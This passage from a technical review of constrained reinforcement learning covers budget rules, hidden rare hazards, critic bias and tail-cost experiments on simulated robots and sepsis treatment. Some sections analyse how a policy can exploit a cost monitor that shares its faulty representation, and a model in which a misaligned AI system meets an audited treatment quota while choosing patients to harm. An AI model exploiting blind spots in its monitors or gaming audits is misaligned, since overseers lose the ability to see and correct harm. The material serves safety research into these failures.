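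$$0.3 + 0.1\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} .$$

With a 1% chance of winning, the permitted rate of being broke after a win is 10.2, or 1,020%. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit has no effect after a win, and the optimal plan is to squander the winnings. The plan can ignore the limit there only because a win is so unlikely, since the money itself doesn't enter the calculation.

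Plans of this kind are time-inconsistent, meaning that they are optimal at the start but not when the decision-maker reconsiders the problem later. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that limits on other statistics, such as variance, also lead to time-inconsistent plans. In their example, the first step brings a loss of 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then adds a loss of 10 in either case, so its total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Another adds 20 if the first loss was 0 and 10 if it was 10, so its total is always 20 and its variance is zero. If the limit on variance is below 25, the controller must choose the second policy and deliberately take a larger loss after a lucky first step.

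Re-planning after each observation can prevent these violations, but it can also lower the reward. After the rocky observation, a planner that applies the limit of 5 again would turn the rover away from tunnel A. But the original plan headed for that tunnel because it counted on the reward from entering it in both cases. When Ho and colleagues tested re-planning on the simplified problem, the violations disappeared and the mean reward fell to 6.12, well below the 10 available from choosing tunnel B at the start. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) traces the underlying mistake to enforcing the limit only at the start of the current plan, without accounting for later planning sessions that will enforce it too.

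### A limit at every reachable history

Ho and colleagues propose to apply the limit at every history the policy can reach, where a history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. At each one, the expected cost already incurred plus the expected cost still to come must be no more than d. An equivalent rule tracks the remaining budget B. If C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under belief b, and γ is the discount factor, then

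$$B_0 = d, \qquad B_{t+1} = \frac{B_t - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma},$$

and the expected future cost at step t must not exceed B_t. Division by γ restates the remainder in the units of the next step. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the rule is plain subtraction.

The rover's remaining budget is still 5 after the observation, because driving up to the tunnels has no cost. Entering tunnel A after a rocky observation has an expected cost of 8, so the rule excludes it, and the best policy takes tunnel B from the start. The same rule would stop the warehouse robot from squeezing past the workers. Once the robot observes the blocked aisle, the side passage has a cost of 100, which exceeds the remaining budget of 25. The robot must therefore wait, and its mean return falls from 19.8 to 19.2.

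The new constraint restores a form of Bellman's principle, provided the planner treats the remaining budget as part of the state. It also makes randomisation unnecessary. If the controller chooses between two options by coin toss, the policy must satisfy the limit after either outcome, so it can skip the toss and take the option with the higher expected reward.

Because costs are never negative, this rule is equivalent to requiring that the expected costs of the actions taken so far never add up to more than d on any history. If the controller observes the state exactly and each action has a known cost, expected and actual costs are the same, and the rule forbids the policy from exceeding the budget in any run. McMahan and Zhu (2023) study that absolute limit in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it suits resources such as fuel, since a car can use only the fuel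 actually in its tank, and prove that finding the best policy under it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

The rule still permits some large costs under uncertainty. Suppose an action costs 500 in a hidden state that has a 1% probability and that the controller cannot detect beforehand. The expected cost is 5, which a budget of 5 allows. The recursive limit therefore prevents only the risks that a policy takes after a warning, and only if the state representation retains that warning. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply to expectations, and suggest that some applications may need recursive limits on probabilities or risk measures instead.

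Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit only the expected future cost, with a threshold that depends on the current state. Suppose the threshold is 5 everywhere, the first step costs 4, and there is a 20% chance of a further cost of 5. Ignoring discounting, the expected future cost is 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 at the start and 5 after the bad outcome, so the policy complies even though an unlucky run costs 9 in total. The rule of Ho and colleagues would leave a budget of only 1 after the first step and exclude this policy. Which rule is better depends on whether the cost uses up a fixed stock, such as fuel, or represents a danger that should stay low from each moment onwards.

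Either way, the controller needs some memory. In an example from Gan and Mandal, episodes begin in one of two equally likely states, and both lead to a third state where one action has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A policy that uses only the current state must never take the action, because the current state doesn't show where the episode began. A policy that also uses the starting state can take it in half the episodes. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard in their model. Their algorithm computes near-optimal actions for policies with memory in polynomial time, if the policy may exceed each limit slightly.

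### What the recursive limit costs in reward

Ho and colleagues compared their method with existing solvers on small simulated problems. They counted a run as a violation if its remaining budget fell below zero. The table shows the share of violating runs and the mean reward for a solver of the standard problem, for the same solver when it plans again at every step, and for the recursive method:

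| Problem | Limit | Standard | Standard with re-planning | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 1 | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 1 | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 1 | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
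| Three tunnels | 1 | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

In the tiger problem, the controller must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and incurs a cost each time it listens for clues. In every row of the results, the standard solver's mean cost was within the limit or no more than about 4% over it, but between 36% and 75% of its runs exceeded the limit. In the three-tunnel problem, the same solver took the tunnel with the highest reward about half the time, even after observing rocks there.

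The recursive method eliminated the violations but earned less reward than the standard solver. The loss was 2% on the medium rock-sampling problem, 17% in the simplified cave, and between 36% and 39% on the other two rock-sampling and tunnel problems with positive rewards. The constraint may not account for all of that loss. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, too high to constrain the policy, their algorithm guaranteed a reward of only 14.9 on the medium rock-sampling problem after 300 seconds, while a solver without constraints reached 23.9. The algorithm searches large problems less efficiently, and on some it may never finish.

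*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) uses the remaining budget in a planner that searches a tree of possible futures while the controller runs. Earlier planners of this type used a single Lagrange multiplier to weight cost throughout the tree. A high multiplier steers the search towards cautious branches with little reward, and a low one steers it towards branches that exceed the budget. Neither suits a plan that should take more risk early and less later. The paper's planner gives each point in the tree its own multiplier, which rises when the expected cost from that point exceeds the remaining budget.

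On a version of the tiger problem, the new planner cut the share of runs over budget from 59% to 27%, but the mean reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. Both planners had a mean cost below the limit of 0.9. In a navigation task, the share of runs over budget fell from 10% to 2% with no clear loss of reward. On a carbon-storage problem with a budget of zero, the new planner did no better, going over budget in nine of ten runs, compared with eight of ten for the old one. Stocco and colleagues explain that when no cost is acceptable, a single high multiplier is enough.

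### When pooling costs is legitimate

Whether these losses of reward are worth accepting depends on what the cost represents. Suppose an operator sends out 100 identical rovers that share a store of spare wheels, and only the total damage matters. If every rover always takes tunnel A, the expected total cost is 500 and the expected total reward is 1,200. Tunnel B has the same expected cost but an expected reward of 1,000. A recursive limit would therefore reduce the expected reward by 200 without reducing the expected damage. In this case, the rovers that find clear ground offset the damage to those that do not, because their unused wheels go to the others.

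A single rover on a single mission can't offset its wheel damage with another rover's lower damage. The average includes outcomes that became unlikely once the rover observed signs of rocks. A clear tunnel in another possible mission lowers that average, but it doesn't reduce the damage to this rover's wheels.

Chong and colleagues partly defend the original formulation. They prove that the policy chosen at the start remains optimal at each later state if the limit there takes account of what the other branches use, so they argue that Bellman's principle survives in modified form. They concede that the lottery example shows a real fault in the constraint. Haviv's proposed solution is a limit that must hold on every run, but no policy could satisfy it in his example, because chance alone takes half of all runs over 12.5%. A limit on expected cost at every reachable history would fail there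 for the same reason. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only outcomes that the policy's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, that means leaving the unavoidable region unconstrained and applying the 12.5% limit to the other branch, where the policy could then choose the option that earns 20.

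## How errors in the state representation hide rare violations

A limit that applies after every observation can prevent a risk only if the controller still has the information that signals the risk when it chooses an action. Most controllers act on a state representation, a set of features or neural network activations computed from sensor readings, rather than on the true state of the world. The monitor that measures cost may also use one. Every representation drops some information, which can include the difference between a safe state and a dangerous one.

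### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when different true states map to the same representation. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) give a medical example in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*. Two patients with similar blood pressure can respond very differently to the same dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, because their blood vessels differ in ways that nobody measures directly. A policy based only on blood pressure has to treat both patients alike.

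The effect on cost is easiest to follow with constructed numbers. Suppose a warehouse robot enters a side passage once per episode. Its camera image looks the same whether the passage is empty or a worker is kneeling behind a shelf, so all these states fall into one cell of the representation. In the training data, a worker is there on 1% of visits, and each of those visits costs 100. The others cost nothing. The cost critic therefore learns to predict

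$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1 .$$

A predicted cost of 1 is the correct average for the cell but is wrong for every state in it. Over 100 visits, the prediction is 1 too high on 99 of them and 99 too low on the other, so the errors cancel. A test that compares total predicted cost with total actual cost would find no bias. Finding the problem requires splitting the visits by their true state.

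Now suppose the policy learns to drive faster, because speed earns reward. The robot reaches the passage sooner, while workers are still leaving it, and meets one on 10% of visits. The true mean cost rises to 10, but the camera image is the same as before, so without retraining the critic still predicts 1. The robot now has the same cost distribution as the 90/10 policy, with a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, even though it cannot recognise hazardous states.

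Retraining the critic on new data would eventually raise its prediction to 10. That corrects the average, but the robot still can't distinguish dangerous visits from safe ones, so it can only enter the passage every time, never, or at random. Limiting expected cost at every reachable history doesn't help either, because the robot never receives a warning and 10 is within the budget of 25.

A neural network can also alias states that the sensors distinguish. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. It points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action, so a representation can be sufficient for the task but not for safety. It warns that hazard information may be "compressed,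 aliased, or difficult to audit" in models with a compact internal state.

The representation is especially likely to lose rare hazards in this way. If a network learns by reducing its squared error in predicting reward, a feature that is present in a share p of states and changes the reward by e accounts for p(1 − p)e² of that error. A hazard present in 1% of states that changes the reward by 1 accounts for about 0.01, while a harmless feature present in half of all states that changes the reward by only 0.5 accounts for about 0.06. A network that can represent only one of them therefore reduces its error more by keeping the harmless feature. This is true however much damage the hazard does, because the network predicts only reward.

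### Errors in the policy and errors in the monitor

Whether anyone notices the robot's rising cost depends on how the monitor measures it. A pressure sensor on the bumper, for example, could record actual contact with a worker. A monitor might instead estimate cost from the same camera representation that the policy uses, in which case it assigns a cost of 1 to every visit:

| Quantity | Worker present on 1% of visits | Worker present on 10% of visits |
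|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, measured from the true state | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1, measured from the true state | 10 | 100 |
| Mean cost, measured from the faulty representation | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1, measured from the faulty representation | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 5, the first kind of monitor shows that the faster robot violates its constraint, while the second shows no change. The second monitor's mean was correct before the robot sped up, but its CVaR was already wrong, because giving every episode the average cost removes the tail of the cost distribution.

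Even with an accurate monitor, training may not fix the right behaviour. Raising the Lagrange multiplier does not correct the critic's error about where the cost arises, so the policy may give up many harmless actions before it avoids the passage.

An error in the policy's representation thus has different effects from an error in the monitor's:

| | Monitor distinguishes the hazard | Monitor does not distinguish it |
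|---|---|---|
| **Policy distinguishes the hazard** | The policy may still take the risk if the budget allows, but the average includes its full cost | The policy can take the risk while measured cost stays low |
| **Policy does not distinguish it** | Accidents occur, and the average includes them | Accidents occur, and measured cost does not reveal them |

A policy has the most room to exploit the case in the top right cell. In the blocked-aisle example, a monitor that recorded a cost of 1 instead of 100 would raise the apparent ratio of gain to cost from 0.06 to 6. When states compete for the budget, a policy that can recognise the blocked aisle would then take this risk ahead of nearly any other.

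When the policy and the monitor share a representation, one fault affects both. Suppose each misses 5% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.25% of cases. If they share a representation and always make the same errors, that rises to 5%. Wang and colleagues identify this kind of common failure as a risk when one model both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions. They add that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. Independence can be hard to achieve, since glare may blind two separate cameras at once.

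Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, start from the premise that an action's safety depends on the true state of the environment, which an agent's observations may misrepresent. They train a separate classifier to predict the parts of the state that matter for safety, and measure its errors on test cases for which they know the true answer. Bayes' rule then converts each output into a probability of danger. Suppose a worker is present on 1% of visits, and the classifier outputs "clear" for 10% of those visits and 95% of the empty ones. The chance that a passage labelled clear contains a worker is

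$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.10}{0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.11\% .$$

The method deliberately overestimates this risk by counting borderline cases as classifier errors. If that raised the assumed miss rate from 10% to 25%, the estimate would rise to about 0.3%. The system then chooses the best action whose estimated probability of violating the constraint is below a threshold. Kim and colleagues report 3 collisions in 10 million actions in their reinforcement learning experiment, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for versions of a standard Lagrangian method that performed the task equally well.

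Their guarantee requires labelled data that cover the situations the system will encounter, and a classifier that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The user must also supply the prior probability of each state, which the policy can change. When the faster robot meets a worker on 10% of visits, the risk behind the same "clear" label rises from 0.11% to about 1.2%. Allowing for classifier errors raises the estimate to 0.3%, which is still too low.

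### Why the lowest cost estimate is usually too low

Errors in the critic can do harm even when they average zero. Suppose a policy chooses between ten actions that earn the same reward and each have a true cost of 5. The critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so each estimate is correct on average. The policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is usually one whose cost the critic has underestimated. The average of that lowest estimate falls as the number of actions grows:

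| Number of actions | Average lowest estimate | True cost of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 5 |

With ten actions, at least one estimate is below 3 in about 82% of decisions, so a policy that limits predicted cost to 3 would usually find an action that appears acceptable even though none is. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in planning with world models, where optimisation can favour actions because the model is too optimistic about their outcomes.

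This selection also draws policies towards actions whose costs the critic estimates poorly. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for nine familiar actions and 4 for a tenth, unfamiliar one. If all ten have a true cost of 5, the policy picks the unfamiliar action about 36% of the time, compared with 10% if all the errors were equally large. If the unfamiliar action's true cost is 10, the policy still picks it about 5% of the time, but would almost never do so if its errors were as small as the others. In a small share of states, the policy therefore takes an action twice as costly as necessary, with no gain in reward.

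The bias arises only when the critic's errors differ between actions. If the critic underestimates all ten costs by the same amount, their ranking does not change, so selection adds no further underestimation. A monitor that measures cost from the true state can detect the bias, because the chosen actions cost 5 on average when the critic predicted 1.9. The same comparison can miss aliasing, as it did in the original 1% case.

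One remedy is to add an uncertainty penalty to each cost estimate. When the true costs are equal, a policy that adds one standard deviation picks the unfamiliar action about 13% of the time instead of 36%. In practice, the standard deviation is unknown, so methods often substitute the disagreement between several critics. This does little about aliasing, because critics that receive the same camera image and train on the same visits will all learn to predict about 1 for the passage. Their disagreement, and therefore the penalty, will be small.

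### The shortage of rare violations in training data

A critic learns about violations mainly from examples of them, which are scarce when the hazard is rare. If a hazard occurs on a share p of visits, the estimate of its contribution to mean cost after n visits has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}} .$$

Reducing this error to 10% takes about 9,900 visits for a hazard that occurs on 1% of visits, and about 99,900 for one that occurs on 0.1%. Training algorithms also update the critic on small random batches of past experience. A violation that makes up 0.1% of the data is absent from about 77% of 256-sample batches.

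The policy's own improvement can make this shortage worse. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox: a safer policy produces fewer violations, so the learned function that predicts danger has less to learn from, and the policy that relies on this function may become less safe. They study tasks in which the aim is to avoid every violation, so there is no budget to spend. The function they analyse assigns each state x the value

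$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right],$$

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a discount factor below one. The value is 1 if the state already violates the constraint. With γ = 0.97, it is about 0.74 when a violation is certain to follow in 10 steps and 0.05 when it is 100 steps away.

Suppose an algorithm estimates F(x) by averaging γ^N over K independent runs from x. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected relative error is at most

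$$\frac{|\ln \gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln \gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} ,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. A policy that takes longer to reach a violation has a higher μ, which raises the second term. They then show that σ is at least as high for a safer policy, meaning one that is less likely to move closer to a violation on its next step. Together, the two results imply that the bound rises as the policy becomes safer.

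A larger bound does not prove a larger error, however. Consider a random walk that starts ten steps from a hazard and moves one step towards it or away from it each time. Yang and colleagues use a similar walk as an illustration. With γ = 0.97 and K = 100, direct calculation gives:

| Chance of moving towards the hazard | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Bound on relative error | Actual relative error (root mean square) |
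|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 34.6 | 521% | 6.1% |

The actual error increases by a factor of about eight for the safer policy, but the bound increases by a factor of almost 300, mostly because of its second term. Unlike the actual error, that term does not shrink as the number of runs grows.

The proof also covers a narrow set of policies, which includes few of those that matter most for rare violations. It compares states that are far from a violation and from which both policies move towards one at least half the time, and it assumes that the mean time to a violation is finite. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of runs and never in the others fails that assumption, because its mean time to a violation is infinite.

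The proposed remedy adds a second, "dual" policy trained to cause violations. When more than 95% of recent states appear safe, the dual policy collects half of the training data. The total amount of data stays the same, and the algorithm reweights the samples to correct for which policy collected them. A penalty keeps the two policies similar, because the sample weights would otherwise become unstable.

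Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robot tasks. In most of them, the dual policy raised the share of violating samples in the training data about tenfold. Without it, that share was below 1% in nearly every task. They also compared predictions with actual outcomes for 100,000 states in four of the navigation tasks, and the errors clustered much more tightly around zero when the dual policy had contributed data. The following results for four tasks are averages over five training runs, with cost measured as the number of violating steps per episode:

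| Task | Cost without dual policy | Cost with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Pushing a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Humanoid speed limit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker speed limit | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |

The improvement in the first task is large relative to the variation between training runs. In the second task, the standard deviations are 0.52 and 0.67, so the difference could be due to chance. Collecting more violating data can also increase cost. When the dual policy started collecting data at a threshold of 50% safe states instead of 95%, average normalised cost across eight tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.020, mainly because of one pushing task.

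These results are for mean cost, so they don't show whether the remaining violations are concentrated in a few episodes. The dual policy can also cause violations only through its own actions. It can steer a robot through a hazard zone, but it can't make the warehouse floor wet, so rare starting conditions stay as rare as before. Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, the only place where deliberate violations are acceptable, and a simulator's designers could make the floor wet themselves.

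### What richer representations change

If missing information hides risk, a fuller representation should help a policy satisfy the same constraint with fewer violations. Liang and colleagues tested this on treatment decisions for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using records of 15,415 intensive care stays. Every four hours, the policies chose among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors. One version used vital signs and laboratory results, and the other added clinical notes and the pattern of record-keeping, which is informative because staff tend to measure and document sicker patients more often.

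A treatment decision cost 1 if it broke rules drawn from sepsis guidelines, such as a ban on high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids. In the constrained versions, the limit on mean cost per decision was 0.10:

| Policy | Estimated value | Guideline violations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| Basic representation, no constraint | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| Richer representation, no constraint | 0.679 | 13.1% |
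| Basic representation, constrained | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| Richer representation, constrained | 0.662 | 5.3% |

Both constrained policies meet the limit, so a compliance check alone would not distinguish them. But the richer representation reduced violations by about a third and raised the estimated value. It also reduced violations in the unconstrained policies, which suggests that some of the basic policy's violations were mistakes that did not increase its reward.

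Liang and colleagues estimated the value of each policy from historical records and did not use any of them to treat patients. The cost does not measure how serious a violation is, and the average rates don't show whether the remaining violations are concentrated in a few patients.

Memory is another part of the representation. A controller that can't observe the true state may need its whole history of actions and observations, but many controllers keep only the most recent ones. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* proves that a policy which satisfies its constraint in a model based on a truncated history can violate it in the real problem. If the controller remembers the last ℓ actions and the observations around them, and the cost of a step is at most 1, the two expected discounted costs differ by no more than

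$$\delta(\ell) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^{\ell}}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

The constant κ measures how quickly old information becomes irrelevant. When two controllers with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the gap between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction κ. The paper lowers the limit from d to d − δ(ℓ) during planning, which guarantees that a policy within the lower limit also meets d.

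The necessary memory can be long. Suppose γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.3. For a memory of five steps, the formula gives an error of 33.6, which guarantees nothing because the expected discounted cost cannot exceed 10. For ten steps, the error is 5.6. For 20 steps, it is 0.16, so a controller with a limit of 1 could plan with a limit of 0.84. In the paper's tests in simulated gridworlds, the learning algorithm converged with several history lengths.

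The assumption about κ fails where a single early warning matters most. If the rover in the cave sees signs of rocks and then learns nothing more about the tunnel, its belief should stay different from that of a rover that saw clear ground. Because this difference never shrinks, κ is zero and the formula gives no useful guarantee at any length. Once the warning drops out of memory, the two situations become aliased. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only expected cost.

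Missing safety information can also make a policy too cautious. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents to cross small grid maps of an island without entering the water. Agents that received only an image of the map learned to assign a low value to nearly every state. They moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and often failed to reach the goal. Agents that also received the distance to the nearest water learned to reach the goal. Mani and colleagues attribute the difference to early failures, which made the image-only agents overestimate risk everywhere. In the warehouse passage, the average prediction is also slightly too high for most states, but the error that matters there is the large underestimate for a few.

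The distance to danger is rarely available, so Mani and colleagues train a model to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The model outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a fixed horizon, and they add these probabilities to the policy's inputs. They report faster learning and fewer violations during training on four simulated tasks, including driving and manipulating a pen with a robot hand.

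Such a model can bring out safety information that the policy would otherwise neglect, but it uses the same observations, so it makes the same prediction for any two states that produce the same camera image. It also faces the shortage of examples that Yang and colleagues describe. When an episode ends without a violation, training labels every state in it as safe up to the horizon, including states where the robot avoided a violation only by luck.

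### The case for coarse inputs

There is also an argument for giving a policy less information. A policy that can't distinguish a rare state from common ones can't reserve its risky behaviour for that state. The earlier three-state example shows both the benefit and the drawback. It has a common state, an occasional state and a rarest state, in which the risky action costs 100, and the budget is 1. Suppose the inputs make the common and the rarest state look the same, so the policy must take the risk equally often in both. The table gives the best policy with full and with coarse inputs, assuming that it knows the correct average gain and cost of each group of states:

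| Gain from risk in the rarest state | Inputs | Mean gain | Share of episodes that cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Full | 1.00 | 1% |
| 100 | Coarse | 0.68 | 0.36% |
| 10 | Full | 0.59 | 0% |
| 10 | Coarse | 0.58 | 0.04% |

When the rare risk brings a large gain, coarse inputs cut the number of severe episodes by almost two thirds, because the policy can no longer use the whole budget on them. When the rare risk brings little gain, a policy with full inputs avoids it entirely. A policy with coarse inputs sometimes takes it by accident, because its inputs don't distinguish the rare state from the common one, where it takes the ordinary risk. The case for withholding information is therefore stronger when the main threat is exploitation than when it is accidents.

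Coarse inputs only partly protect against this. They stop a policy from choosing a different action in the rare state, but not from reaching that state more often. The faster warehouse robot increased its share of dangerous visits tenfold without being able to recognise any of them. A policy may also infer the missing information from other signals, such as the time of day or its own memory of recent events.

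*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) offers some theoretical support for restricting inputs. In its model, a designer delegates medical treatment to an AI system that may share the designer's aims or work against them. The designer fixes the share of patients to be treated, and the system chooses which ones. The system has to meet this quota only in expectation, and an audit of the treatment rate does not show whether it treated the right patients. Detailed data that help an aligned system find the patients whom treatment will benefit can also help a misaligned system find those whom it will harm.

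In their worked case, treatment would help 4/9 of patients. Each successful treatment is worth +1 and each failed one −1. If the system has unrestricted data and treats 4/9 of patients, the designer's payoff is +4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. They then restrict the data so that every group the system can identify has a success rate of at least 1/3, and lower the treatment rate to 1/6. The payoff is then +1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst.

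Part of this improvement comes from treating fewer people. With unrestricted data and the same treatment rate of 1/6, the best and worst cases would be +1/6 and −1/6, so restricting the data reduces the worst loss by two thirds without changing the best case. This works because the system can still identify patients who are certain to benefit but can't identify a group that is certain not to. Fudenberg and Liang prove that one-sided restrictions of this kind are optimal whenever the designer relies on the system at all but gives enough weight to the worst case. If treatment would help most patients, the restriction instead applies to evidence of success.

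Fudenberg and Liang's worst case assumes an AI system that deliberately minimises the designer's payoff. A policy trained under an average cost constraint seeks reward and causes harm as a side effect, so the figures probably overstate the harm it would do. The model also leaves out ordinary prediction errors, which they treat as a separate problem. These errors cause the accidents that coarse inputs make more likely. The model supports withholding selected information from a policy that might exploit it, but not the broader claim that less information is safer. It also gives no reason to withhold the same information from the monitor, which needs to recognise the rare state to record what happens there.

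## What experiments on simulated robots and language models show

Trained neural networks seldom solve a constrained problem exactly, so only experiments can show how they behave under an average constraint. Researchers have run such experiments with simulated robots and language models.

### Why multiplier training ignores the tail

The usual training method replaces the constraint with a penalty. Given a Lagrange multiplier λ, the policy maximises

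$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d) .$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\} ,$$

where C̄ is the mean cost of recent episodes and η is a small step size. With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, four policies would produce these updates:

| Cost of the policy's episodes | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Change in λ |
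|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in every episode | 40 | 40 | +0.15 |
| 400 in one episode out of ten, otherwise 0 | 40 | 400 | +0.15 |
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 10 | −0.15 |
| 100 in one episode out of ten, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | −0.15 |

The last row is the 90/10 policy. Its multiplier falls, so the next policy update gives cost less weight.

The policy update also gives no extra weight to the tail of the cost distribution. The penalty for an episode is λ times its cost, so one episode that costs 400 adds the same penalty as ten that cost 40 each. Tetteh and Fleming add that, with neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that a policy will meet even the mean constraint.

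### Tail costs in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a small robot must reach goals without entering hazard zones. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot must press buttons. Three of the methods (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) use a multiplier. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the limit on expected cost into each policy update.

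After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes with a new layout each time. The budget was 25. The table gives averages over training runs, with CVaR at α = 0.1:

| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
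| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so no method was tail-safe on any of the tasks. In eight of the nine rows, mean cost also exceeded the budget, so those policies are not examples of meeting a constraint on average while concentrating risk in the tail.

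CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 is within the budget of 25, but its CVaR is 139. A table that listed only mean cost, as Safety-Gymnasium tables usually do, would show CPO as the only method that meets the budget. The 19 is an average over three training runs, so a single run may still have exceeded 25.

In a second set of experiments, Tetteh and Fleming trained policies on four navigation tasks, including PointPush1, where the robot must push a box. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC, their adaptation of the risk-averse algorithm ORAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76 on the same task. No method was tail-safe on any of the four tasks, and no mean return exceeded 8.

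### Tightening the constraints

Perhaps a stricter constraint would have brought the tail under control. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs from four families of stricter methods, 29 of them on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

| Family | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | A critic predicts the worst violation still to come. The policy seeks reward where the critic predicts safety and otherwise minimises the predicted violation. | 13 |
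| Budget as state | The policy observes the share of its budget that remains. Once that share is negative, a penalty replaces the reward. | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | The multiplier rises with the tail cost of recent episodes instead of their mean. | 12 |
| Tail-cost critic | A critic predicts a distribution of future cost for each action, and the policy pays a penalty based on its upper tail. | 9 |

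The second family resembles the remaining-budget rule for the rover in the cave. The remaining share z starts at 1 and falls by c_t/d at each step, so with a budget of 25, z reaches zero after 25 violating steps. The rover's rule forbids actions that would exceed the budget in expectation, whereas this method only removes the incentive to exceed it.

In the third family, the multiplier's signal is noisy because it comes from only the ten most recent training episodes. When the multiplier tracks CVaR at α = 0.1, it depends only on the worst of the ten, and there is a 35% chance that none of them comes from the worst tenth of the policy's distribution. Some runs instead used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which depends on all ten.

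All four families failed in the same way on PointGoal1. As the penalty on cost increased, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The methods that use a multiplier kept a high return only when the multiplier was near zero, and their mean costs were then far over budget. On PointButton1, the two families tested had a return near zero and a CVaR between 200 and 420 at every setting.

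Each of these runs used a different configuration and a single training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Only 17 policies on PointGoal1, one of them trained without a constraint, went through the standard 100-episode evaluation. Because the pattern held across four quite different mechanisms, bad luck is unlikely to explain it, but the runs don't show what does. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty strong enough to keep it out of them also keeps it away from its goals.

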